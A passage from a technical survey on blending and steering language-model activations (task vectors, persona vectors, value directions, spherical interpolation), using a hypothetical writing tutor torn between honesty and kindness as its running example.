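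Li's first method, text embedding interpolation, replaces the embeddings of the written instruction with a blend of those for the two familiar tasks:

e = (1 − α)e₁ + αe₂, with α = i/N

Here i is the current time step and N is usually the average number of steps a task takes. So the robot starts with the instruction for the first task, receives the midpoint between the two instructions halfway through, and ends with the instruction for the second task.

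The second method, text latent interpolation, works on activations. Li ran π₀ on 20 demonstrations of each familiar task, recorded the activations at the instruction's tokens in every layer, and averaged them over all time steps. This gave one set of vectors, T₁, for the first task and another, T₂, for the second. These vectors carried most of the information about a task. With a blank instruction, π₀ completed 16–28% of familiar tasks, depending on the task group, and adding the vectors for the task raised this to 81–94%.

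For a recombined task, the robot receives the new task's written instruction, and the method changes each activation h to

h + [(1 − α)T₁ + αT₂] − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁]

This simplifies to

h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

At the start, the method adds the first task's vectors and subtracts the second's, and at the end it does the reverse. At α = 0.5 the two parts cancel, so it adds nothing.

The table gives success rates in percent. The 20 tasks fall into two groups of ten.

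| Method | First group | Second group | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| Text embedding interpolation | 42 | 41 | 41.5 |
| Text latent interpolation | 85 | 81 | 83 |
| Both methods together | 85 | 69 | 77 |
| Text latent interpolation with a blank instruction | 33 | 18 | 25 |
| Abrupt switch from one written instruction to the other | 72 | 66 | 69 |

The rise from 9% to 83% came from text latent interpolation, with the new task's instruction still in place. Averaging embeddings did worse than switching from one written instruction to the other halfway through. The blended instructions in the middle of the run may have hindered the robot. The timing also differed, since the switch gave the second task full weight from the halfway point, while averaging did so only at step N.

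Li reports no run with a fixed α, so none of these figures measures the effect of a constant halfway instruction. By the formula, text latent interpolation adds nothing at α = 0.5, so the robot would be back to its written instruction and its 9% success rate. For text embedding interpolation, the effect of a constant midpoint is unknown. The experiment shows that a model can move from one skill to another on a schedule, but not that it can act on an instruction between the two.

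Text latent interpolation never succeeded on one task, in which the robot was told to move the bowl that was next to the plate onto the stove. The robot kept putting the bowl on the plate, as in the first of the two familiar tasks being blended. Li suspects that the first task's influence was too strong to remove or the second's too weak to take over.

Further tests suggest that the vectors represented locations rather than the objects named in the instructions, so that "pick up the cream cheese" meant moving to a certain place. In one group of ten familiar tasks, the target objects were always in one of two places. Li used only two instructions, one for each place, regardless of the target object. π₀ still succeeded 94% of the time, picking up whatever was there even when the object named in the instruction was elsewhere in the scene. When Li moved the targets to new places, success fell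 to zero. Similarly, a vector taken from answers in which a tutor was honest about weak stories might represent only the habit of calling stories weak. Blending it with a kindness vector would then change how often the tutor criticizes, but not how truthful it is about other matters.

### Choices without a half

A picture can be half lion because it has many parts, and a lion's mane can go with a cat's face. A long reply from the tutor also has parts, so it could be frank about the plot and gentle about the prose, and a reader could see both endpoints in it. But if the student asks whether to submit the story tonight, there is no answer halfway between "yes" and "no" unless the tutor finds a third one, such as "after one more draft."

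Image generators also have an advantage over language models because they revise the whole picture at each step. Alternating between prompts for two animals from step to step can therefore produce one animal that combines both. An ordinary language model adds words without revising the earlier ones, so alternating between descriptions of honesty and kindness could leave a harsh sentence next to a flattering one.

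The robot uses its skills at different times, whereas a value usually applies throughout. A tutor following Li's schedule would begin its reply bluntly and end it kindly. Some students might like that reply, but a comforting lie in the last sentence would still break the instruction "Be strictly honest, even when the truth hurts."

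## Averaging the internal representations of two tasks

Li made the robot's task vectors by averaging a model's activations while it performed a task. Researchers had already used a similar technique on language models, with tasks such as adding a number or translating a word. These tasks are far simpler than following a value, but each has a right answer, so an experimenter can see whether a blend of two task vectors produces one task's answer, the other's, or something in between.

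### One vector for a prompt full of examples

A language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given "France → Paris", "Japan → Tokyo" and "Italy →", it continues with "Rome" without being told to name capitals. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a single activation, which they called a task vector, can often replace all the examples.

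Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) describe how to extract a task vector in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. For the task of copying the first of two numbers, they wrote 100 prompts, each with 60 examples such as "17@52=17" and a final unanswered query such as "34@81=". They recorded the activation at the last "=" in every layer and averaged it over the prompts. They then gave the model a query with no examples and, one layer at a time, replaced the activation at "=" with that layer's average. They took the task vector from the layer where this gave the highest accuracy. In Llama-3 8B, this was layer 14 for copying and layer 19 for translating numbers.

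### A model that could have added four

Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model, with about 86 million parameters, on ten tasks, from adding 0 to adding 9. Each training prompt contained examples of only one task. They then tested the model on prompts that mixed examples of "add 2" and "add 6". Here α is the share of examples that add 6.

The addition test is the clearest case of a mixture where a compromise was available. For the query 31, the two tasks give 33 and 37, and a compromise would be 35. The model had learned to add 4, so it could have answered 35, but it split its probability between 33 and 37 roughly in proportion to each task's share of the examples, with about half on each at α = 0.5. A second model, trained to retrieve one character from a string of eight, did the same with the second and sixth characters.

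However, half the examples in the prompt fit "add 2" and half fit "add 6", so the model had no reason to add 4. With value descriptions, one response can fit both. For example, a tactful reply to the student may fit both "be honest" and "be kind".

Larger models also produced mixtures, but less even ones. Xiong and colleagues gave Llama-3 70B example sums with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, 20 of each. For "91 + 83", the model assigned one form of the answer a probability of 52% and the others between 11% and 22% each. The four forms had unequal influence despite having equal numbers of examples, as also happened with two written instructions in one prompt.

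### Vectors in the middle, answers at the ends

The experiments so far mixed examples rather than vectors. To see the effect inside a model, Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors from mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B and plotted them in two dimensions. The vector for a prompt that mixed two tasks lay roughly on the line between the two single-task vectors, at a position that followed the proportion of examples from each task. The plot used only the two directions that best separate the tasks, so it shows little about the model's other 4,094 dimensions.

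Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They studied function vectors, which resemble task vectors but come from selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. By blocking attention to all but one example at a time, they obtained a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The heads gave more weight to examples that identify the task unambiguously. For instance, "NATO → NATO" fits both copying a word and capitalizing it, so it would get less weight than "cat → CAT". If the tutor's developer used sample replies instead of descriptions, replies praising an excellent story would have little effect on α, since an honest tutor and a kind one would both write them.

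Xiong and colleagues then inserted weighted averages of two task vectors directly into the model. They tested two pairs of tasks, copying the first or second number and translating a number into German or Italian, with 100 queries at each setting. The model gave probability to both tasks' answers, as it did with mixed examples, but more of the probability went to irrelevant outputs, and the probabilities changed less evenly with α. In the translation test, irrelevant outputs together took a large share, although the German and Italian answers usually remained the two most likely.

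Neither pair of tasks has an obvious compromise, since no language is halfway between German and Italian. Averaging the vectors for "add 2" and "add 6" would have been a better test, but Xiong and colleagues did not do this. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that the average would produce "add 4". In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, they found that Llama-3 8B represents the number to be added partly by its position in cycles of length 2, 5 and 10, like the hands of three clocks.

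In a simplified example, each clock has a hand of length 1. We average the hands for 2 and 6, then measure how well the average matches each task by taking the dot product of the average with that task's hands.

| Clock | Match with "add 2" | Match with "add 4" | Match with "add 6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 hours | 0.65 | −0.81 | 0.65 |
| 10 hours | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
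| Total | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.75 |

On the five-hour clock, 6 is in the same place as 1, so the average points to 1.5, directly opposite 4. The averaged vector matches both endpoints better than it matches "add 4", which would favor a mixture. The example leaves out two other dimensions that Hu and colleagues found to track the number's overall size, and these could favor 4.

### A weighted sum over tasks

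Xiong and colleagues suggest thinking of a language model as a weighted sum over the tasks it might be doing:

p(output | prompt) ≈ sum over tasks of p(output | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

They call this an oversimplification, but it accounts for the addition result. If "add 2" and "add 6" each have a weight of one half, then 33 and 37 each get a probability of one half, and 35 gets none unless "add 4" also has some weight. On this reading, α changes how likely each task is but not the tasks themselves.

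The mixture of tasks does not last. Xiong and colleagues report "generation collapse": after the first token, the model tends to continue with a single task. The weighted sum predicts this too, because each token the model writes becomes part of the prompt and changes the weights:

new weight of a task ∝ old weight · p(token | task)

Once the answer to "91 + 83" begins with the French word "cent", the English and Spanish tasks have almost no weight left.

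Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied a similar account to personas, which are closer to values. They gave Llama-3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers from a character such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, while also adding a steering vector for that character. They modeled the odds that the model would answer in character as

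log odds = a·c + b + γNˢ

where c is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and s are fitted numbers. The model's predictions for settings left out of the fit correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98.

When log odds rise linearly, probabilities rise in an S-shape, fastest in the middle, as the attention weights in image generators do. This may be why averaged task vectors gave an uneven response. Because the model could answer only yes or no, the persona results measure only how often it acts in character.

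### What this predicts for the tutor

Suppose a blend gives the honest and kind tutors equal weight at the start of a long reply and gives a tactful tutor none. An opening such as "Your story" is equally likely from both, so the weights stay the same. Then the model happens to write a sentence that is three times as probable from the honest tutor as from the kind one. The weight of honesty rises from 50% to 75%. A second such sentence raises it to 90% and a third to 96%. The student gets a review that sounds undecided for a line or two and is blunt from then on. Another student with the same story might get a review that turns flattering just as quickly.

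How the developer inserts the blend could change this:

- If they insert it once, just before the reply, later sentences depend increasingly on the text already written. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to be active only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer, so one insertion may have little direct effect on the rest of a long reply.
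- If they add a steering vector at every token, its contribution to the log odds stays the same while evidence from the text accumulates. By the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the reply would still commit to one value, provided the tutor's own sentences act like examples.
- If they overwrite the task information at every token, the weights stay at one half. Each word then comes from an average of the two tutors' probabilities, much as if the developer had mixed the output probabilities directly, and a harsh sentence could end in praise.

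The model commits to one of the two tasks anew in each conversation. At α = 0.3, about 700 of 1,000 students would get an honest review and 300 a kind one. Two students who submitted the same story would get conflicting verdicts with probability 2α(1 − α), or 42%.

A single conversation with many replies falls between these two cases, because earlier replies stay in the prompt. Suppose each description counts as much as one example, and the tutor chooses its next reply in proportion to the examples so far. After one honest reply, the chance that the next is honest is two-thirds. Over a very long conversation, the share of honest replies is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100%. If each description counts as much as ten examples, the share usually settles within about 11 percentage points of one half. Stronger descriptions would therefore make each conversation more balanced, but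 each reply would still be either honest or kind.

These predictions fail if the possibilities in the weighted sum include the tactful tutor and the blend gives it weight. This is plausible because the training data contains many tactful reviews, and the arithmetic experiments cannot rule it out.

### Averages that give an in-between answer

Averaging did produce an intermediate result in some later experiments. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small models on three tasks at a time. They then replaced the part of each activation that represents the task with a randomly weighted average of the three task vectors, and compared the output with the same weighted average of the correct predictions.

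One set of tasks was linear regression, in which the model multiplies six inputs by hidden weights and outputs the sum. The average of two tasks' correct answers is also the correct answer to a third task, whose weights are the average of theirs. For example, if one task multiplies 10 by 2 and the other multiplies it by 6, the average of 20 and 60 is 40, which is 10 times 4. With the averaged vectors, the typical distance from the target fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The result is a compromise between the two tasks, but an imprecise one, since the correct outputs are typically only about 2.4 from zero.

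The form of the output may explain why the regression model gave an intermediate answer and the GPT-2 model did not. A regression model outputs a single number, so if the answer could be 20 or 60, it can express that uncertainty only by giving a number in between. GPT-2, like the tutor, produces tokens. It assigns a probability to each possible token, so it can keep 33 and 37 as separate options.

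Yan and colleagues also used loaded dice and sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. In both cases, the averaged vectors moved the models' probabilities closer to the intended average. For the sequences, the mismatch, measured by KL divergence (zero for identical distributions), fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Using only the task with the largest weight gave 0.09, and random vectors of the same length gave 0.22, so the models were combining tasks, not just picking the likeliest one. With dice, choosing one die and keeping it for every roll gives a mixture, but drawing every roll from the average of two dice gives a compromise, because it is the same as rolling a third die with intermediate odds.

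*A 211K Parameter Foundation Model* (2026) provides a looser example from vision. A task vector specifies which organ a small network should mark in a medical scan. Over a short range between the vectors for "kidney" and "lower lobe of the lung", the network marked the whole lung. This output was meaningful and matched neither task, but it was a broader version of the second task rather than a midpoint.

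Vectors can also combine parts of different tasks. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) tested sums such as

last capital = first capital + last item − first item

Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the combined vector should produce "Paris", the capital of the last country listed. Combining vectors this way worked for some tasks and failed for others. The result resembles a conjunction, because one answer reflects both "last" and "capital". A tutor that kept the honest tutor's verdict and the kind tutor's tone would similarly need to separate what a reply says from how it says it.

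A model may not represent a new task as a blend of familiar ones. When Yan and colleagues trained models on many tasks, the activations for unfamiliar tasks were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the main familiar ones. In the dice experiment, suppressing the familiar tasks' directions removed more than 100% of the benefit of context on those tasks but only 12% on unfamiliar ones. Suppressing a separate set of directions removed 4% of the benefit on familiar tasks and 96% on unfamiliar ones. If a model treats a value between honesty and kindness as an unfamiliar task, the vector for that value need not be near the line between the vectors for the other two.

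Value descriptions are instructions, while most task vectors come from examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that instructions and examples yield different vectors and that adding both usually improved performance, though for some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much.

The test closest to interpolating between values would be to average persona vectors, insert the average into a model, and read its replies. Yan and colleagues tracked Llama-3.1 8B's activations as it processed up to 128 statements by one of three characters, and the weight on that character rose from one-third to 0.95. They did not steer the model with blended persona vectors, but list this as future work.

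## Adding value directions to the activations

A developer can also keep the model's activations and add a direction to them. The tutor's developer would add a kindness direction at every token of a reply and adjust it with one number, the steering strength c. Most tests of this method have used personality traits or writing styles, but two studies from 2026 steer models towards lists of values.

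### From a description to a direction

The usual recipe comes from Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 named the resulting directions persona vectors. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, apply it to both ends of each Big Five trait:

1. The researchers write a short description of the trait. For "compassionate", it mentions cooperation, empathy and trust.
2. A large language model turns the description into five pairs of opposite system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring guide.
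3. The model they want to steer answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other half is for testing.
4. The researchers average the activations over the answers and subtract: v = average with the trait − average without it.
5. While the model writes new answers, they add the result at one layer: new activation = old activation + c·v.

The recipe needs no training, and c can take any value, including negative ones that push the model away from the trait.

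### When adding is the same as blending

Suppose the developer subtracts the average activation under the honesty description, h₀, from the average under the kindness description, h₁. Adding this direction to h₀ gives

h₀ + c(h₁ − h₀) = (1 − c)h₀ + ch₁

This is linear interpolation with α = c, and c above 1 extrapolates. Each token's activation can differ from the average h₀, but steering shifts all the activations by the same amount, so the equation still holds for the average.

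A persona vector for kindness has different endpoints, because it runs from unkind answers to kind ones. An unsteered model already lies somewhere between them. If it is 70% of the way to the kind answers, c = 0.3 takes it the rest of the way and c = 1 takes it far beyond.

Adding two separate directions is a different operation. Let b be the average activation with neither description, and let v₀ = h₀ − b and v₁ = h₁ − b be the directions for honesty and kindness. Then

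midpoint of the endpoints = b + ½v₀ + ½v₁

both directions in full = b + v₀ + v₁

The midpoint is b plus half of each direction. Adding both directions in full is meant to produce a conjunction, a reply as honest as the honest tutor's and as kind as the kind tutor's. The resulting point lies on the same line from b as the midpoint, but twice as far out. Most experiments with two directions add both in full, so they test for conjunctions rather than intermediate values.

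### How far one direction can be turned up

Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score steered answers for each trait from 0 to 100.

| Trait | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

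All five scores rise with c, but at different rates. Carelessness rises mostly between 0 and 1, and nervousness mostly between 1 and 2. The unsteered model is already compassionate, so a compassion dial can lower compassion more than it can raise it. Self-interest barely rises, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. The developer would therefore have to calibrate each dial separately. The scores seem sound, since the judge's ratings on a sample of 200 answers correlated with those of three human experts at an average of 0.91.

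Much stronger steering is counterproductive. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors at strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. A strength of 1 already adds the whole distance between answers with and without the behavior, so the study tests exaggeration more than blending.

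Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply telling the same model whom to be. The table gives average trait scores.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting for general dispositions and much worse for roles that require specific knowledge, such as Marie Curie. "Put kindness first" resembles a disposition, but a long specification full of particular rules may be closer to one of those roles. Steering also produced less coherent output, which the trait scores don't measure. Its average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

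Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, measured actions as well as impressions. They built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then had the model play the dictator game with $100. The average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at c = 3. Above c = 3, the model's stated reasons began to conflict with its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

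Negative strengths were less reliable. Gifts fell slightly as c decreased to −2, then rose as it decreased further, so the method failed the test of steady change. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in the model's activations. A developer who wants a blend of "keep everything" and "give half" would therefore do better to collect answers under both descriptions and subtract their average activations than to use an altruism vector with a negative strength.

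Moderate steering strengths produce coherent text and average behavior between the extremes. It is unclear whether individual actions are also intermediate, because Sun and Zhang's average gifts are as consistent with a mix of large and small gifts as with moderate gifts each time. In their prisoner's dilemma, the model can only cooperate or defect, so steering could only change how often it cooperated.

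Their results also give a reason for caution about model judges, whose ratings did not always match what the steered model did. In a game where the player compensates someone for an earlier loss, altruism ratings tripled between c = 0 and c = 5, while the amount paid rose by only 50%. In a game about trusting a partner who had previously broken trust, a forgiveness vector made the model talk about rebuilding confidence, and the judge rated it more forgiving, but the model sent its partner less money. Similarly, a judge might rate a steered tutor as kinder because of its tone, even if its verdict on the story had become harsher.

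### Two directions at once

The most favorable evidence for adding directions comes from Feng and colleagues, who combined "inventive" and "nervous" at c = 1 each.

| Directions added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

With both vectors added, each trait kept nearly all of the score it had alone. The side effects on carelessness also added up, with the inventive vector raising it by 0.7 points, the nervous vector by 7.7, and the two together by 8.4. But this is only one pair of traits, and the nervousness score of 44.8 is well below the 96.8 that the nervous vector reached at c = 2. The result shows that moderate pushes can add up, but not that a reply can express both traits in full.

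Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, with c = 2.5 for each vector. They compared each trait's score in the pair with its score alone:

- In 64 pairs (37%), both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points.
- In 67 pairs (39%), one trait scored at least 50 while the other lost more than 20 points. This is dominance.
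- In 40 pairs (23%), both traits lost more than 20 points.

Some of the 64 successes were easy cases, because conscientiousness and a few other traits score high in this model without steering and can pass even if their vector does nothing. Among the 120 pairs without such a trait, only 35 kept both traits, 45 had one dominant trait and 40 lost both. No other pairs lost both. If the tutor's model is already honest and kind, adding both directions is therefore unlikely to destroy both traits, but it may not add much either. Zeng and colleagues report one result per pair without repeats, so the totals are more informative than any single pair's result.

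Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared ways of combining two vectors for writing traits such as sarcasm, formality and rhyme. They first found the layer and strength that made each trait strongest while average coherence stayed at 75 or more. They then combined the vectors in four ways:

- "Overlap removed" subtracts from one vector the part that lies along the other, then adds the two.
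- "Different layers" adds each vector at its own layer.
- "Average" takes the mean of the two vectors at their tuned strengths.
- "Equal lengths" rescales both vectors to the same length before averaging them, then multiplies the result by a fixed number. The researchers tried this at layers 16 and 20.

The table shows the average change in trait score compared with steering for one trait, and the coherence of the answers. Traits and coherence are both scored from 0 to 100.

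| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: change | Qwen2.5 7B: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: change | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lowered trait expression by at least 15 points, and the methods that kept the text coherent often left one trait noticeably weaker than the other. These are failures if the goal is a conjunction, but a lower score is not necessarily bad for an intermediate value, since the average is the midpoint of two steered models and each trait should weaken somewhat. Low coherence is a problem for both goals. When Subbiah and colleagues combined four traits in emails and summaries, most methods left the traits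 absent or reversed.

They also found that many vectors lost much of their effect on emails and summaries, compared with the short questions used to build them. A kindness vector built from general advice might therefore need recalibrating before use on short stories.

### Why the results differ

These experiments probably differ most in steering strength. Adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length moves the activation by 1.4 times the length of one vector at c = 1, and by 3.5 times that length at c = 2.5. Coherence falls as steering gets stronger, so a pair of vectors can fail at a strength that works for each one alone. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector for maximum effect within their coherence limit, which left little room to add another.

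The choice of pairs also matters. Feng and colleagues picked two traits with nearly perpendicular vectors and meanings that do not conflict. Zeng and colleagues tested every pair, including conflicting ones such as "somber" and "humorous". But conflict in meaning does not explain all the failures, because "evil" and "sarcastic" go together easily in fiction and still lost strength when combined.

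Overlap between two vectors is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether they will interfere. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the average cosine similarity was 0.24 for pairs that lost both traits, 0.13 for pairs that kept both and −0.02 for pairs in which one dominated. The group with the least average overlap did not keep both traits, although it should have if overlap alone caused interference.

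Whether a vector works at all can depend on the layer where it is added. In Feng and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the careless vector produced a score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. If two traits work best at different layers, adding both at the same layer could therefore make one dominate the other. This is less likely to explain Zeng and colleagues' failures, because the best layers for their traits were close together. Rerunning their 171 pairs at c = 1 would show how many of the failures come from strength alone.

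### Directions made to work together

One way to reduce interference between steering vectors is to account for the earlier vectors when training each new one. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) train a linear classifier to distinguish activations on text high in a trait from activations on text low in it, and use the classifier's weights as the steering vector. For the next trait, they train on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already steered towards the earlier traits at random strengths, so the new vector is trained to work whether or not the earlier ones are active.

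They tested Llama 3 8B on a profile with high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, so a large increase suggests that the text is becoming incoherent.

| Vectors | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
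| Trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Sequential training moved all three traits much further and did less damage to the text, although perplexity still rose by 46%. The model described itself in sentences of under 15 words, so the test does not show how coherent a long reply would be. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that the safe strength for each trait falls as more traits become active.

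Another approach is to extract a single direction for the combination. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected self-descriptions from more than 2,100 fictional characters played by a language model. They scored each character on eight styles of thinking from Carl Jung's theory of personality, which they treat only as a convenient set of labels. To get a direction for a pair of styles, they added each character's two scores, then subtracted the average activations of the ten lowest-scoring characters from those of the ten highest. In Llama 3.1 8B, one such direction changed the scores for both logical analysis and exploring possibilities.

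Zai and colleagues then checked how much of each joint direction they could rebuild from the two single directions:

joint direction = w₁ · direction 1 + w₂ · direction 2 + remainder

With the joint direction scaled to length 1, the remainder had an average length of 0.38 in Llama, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B. A remainder of 0.38 means that the joint direction is about 22 degrees from the closest combination of the two single directions. Adding single directions therefore gets close to the joint direction but misses part of it. Zai and colleagues did not steer the models with the rebuilt directions, so we don't know whether the missing part affects behavior. Their scores also came from questionnaires that the steered models answered about themselves.

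The tutor's developer could use this method to steer toward tact directly, by extracting a direction from replies that are both honest and kind. Ranking replies by the lower of their two scores would favor a tactful review with 7 for each over a brutal one with 10 for honesty and 4 for kindness. Adding the scores would be risky because both reviews total 14.

### Directions for an organization's values

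Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, steered models towards 21 workplace values, such as integrity, innovation and confidentiality. They used a set of scenarios, each tagged with the values it involves. The obvious way to make a vector for one value is to take the scenarios tagged with it and compare answers that follow all the tagged values with answers that violate them all. A scenario tagged with both confidentiality and innovation then contributes the same two answers to both vectors.

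The 21 vectors were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.94 in the three models tested. They mostly represented compliance in general, much like the obedience that Han and colleagues found in vectors from value prompts. Such vectors are useless as endpoints because, at a similarity of 0.94, two directions are only 20 degrees apart, so moving α from 0 to 1 would hardly change the vector added to the activations.

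VIAS isolates one value at a time. The model answers the same scenario under two prompts, one listing all the relevant values and one leaving out the target value. A judge model checks both answers. The researchers keep the pair only if the first answer complies with the target value, the second does not, and both comply with at least half of the other values. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 to 803 passed. The mean absolute cosine similarity fell to about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and to 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

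The table gives the percentage of 800 test scenarios in which a model's answer complied with every tagged value.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Prompt listing the values | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| VIAS steering | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Prompt and VIAS steering | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

Prompting beat steering on two of the three models, and combining the two did best on all three. The gains over prompting alone were not statistically significant for Qwen (p = 0.108) or Mistral (p = 0.054). Phi gained more when the researchers steered at layer 16, but not when they steered at layer 27.

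The measure counts an answer as compliant only if it satisfies every relevant value, but it does not show that a developer can set the values separately. The steering in the table adds one vector, averaged over all 21 values, to every scenario. Mittal and colleagues also tried using only the directions for the values tagged in each scenario, with a different weighting, and compliance was slightly lower on every model. In a further test, they steered towards one value at a time and divided the average change in that value by the average size of the changes in the others. A ratio above 1 would mean that compliance with the target value rose by more than the other values changed on average. The ratios were −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi, so making the directions less similar was not enough to give independent control. In Qwen and Mistral, compliance with the target value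 fell.

People may not be able to agree on what counts as compliance in these scenarios either. Two human annotators labeled 248 combinations of answer and value, and their agreement with each other was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each agreed more with the judge model, at 0.40 or slightly higher. Differences of two or three percentage points between methods are hard to interpret when the labels are this uncertain.

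### Steering towards one person's values

A tutor might also adapt to the values of each student. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory. They surveyed 959 people in the United States with a 57-item questionnaire and selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. They then had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which values conflict. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, 25% of requests for personal advice contained such a conflict.

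Their system picks the values to emphasize for each request. For every value it calculates

priority = importance to the person × relevance to the request

Importance is measured relative to the person's own average, so it can be negative. Relevance is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to start a company. Their importance scores are 1.2 for independence, 0.9 for security, 0.4 for achievement and 1.5 for protecting nature. Multiplying these by relevance scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 gives priorities of 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0. The system would select independence and security, although this person cares most about protecting nature.

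The system then adds the steering vectors for the two selected values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used only two because more vectors tended to dilute one another and made the text less stable, which fits the results for combined writing traits. In the example, the two values favor opposite decisions. If their vectors also point in partly opposite directions, they will partly cancel when added, and the advice may be close to what the model would produce without steering.

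The model matched people's profiles better when the prompt named only the two selected values than when it gave the whole profile of 19. Adding steering vectors to the short prompt improved the match further. The best results came from combining the prompt with small trained additions to the model's weights, one for each value. Values related to personal success and power were the hardest to steer towards, as self-interest was in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

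## Straight and curved paths between representations

The blends described so far all move in a straight line from one activation to another. Every point on that line is an average of the two, and a model may never produce anything like it on its own. The activations that a model does produce tend to lie near a curved surface, called a manifold. A straight line between two of them can leave the manifold, just as a straight line from London to Tokyo passes through the Earth's interior. Several research groups have therefore tried paths that follow the curve. Most of their experiments use weekdays, numbers or fictional characters, while the main study of values measures how value vectors are arranged without blending them.

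### Where the midpoint falls

The simplest curved manifold is a circle. If two vectors of length 1 are separated by an angle θ, then

length of their midpoint = cos(θ/2)

This is 0.71 at 90 degrees, 0.5 at 120 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees. Spherical interpolation avoids the loss of length by moving along the arc:

h(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) · h₀ + sin(αθ) · h₁] / sin θ

On the circle of months, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1), the midpoint is (0.71, 0.71), which lies on the circle between February and March. For January and July the formula fails because it divides by sin 180°, which is zero. Two paths around the circle are equally short, one through April and one through October, and the endpoints alone don't determine which to take. The formula also assumes that the manifold is a sphere, but a real one can have another shape.

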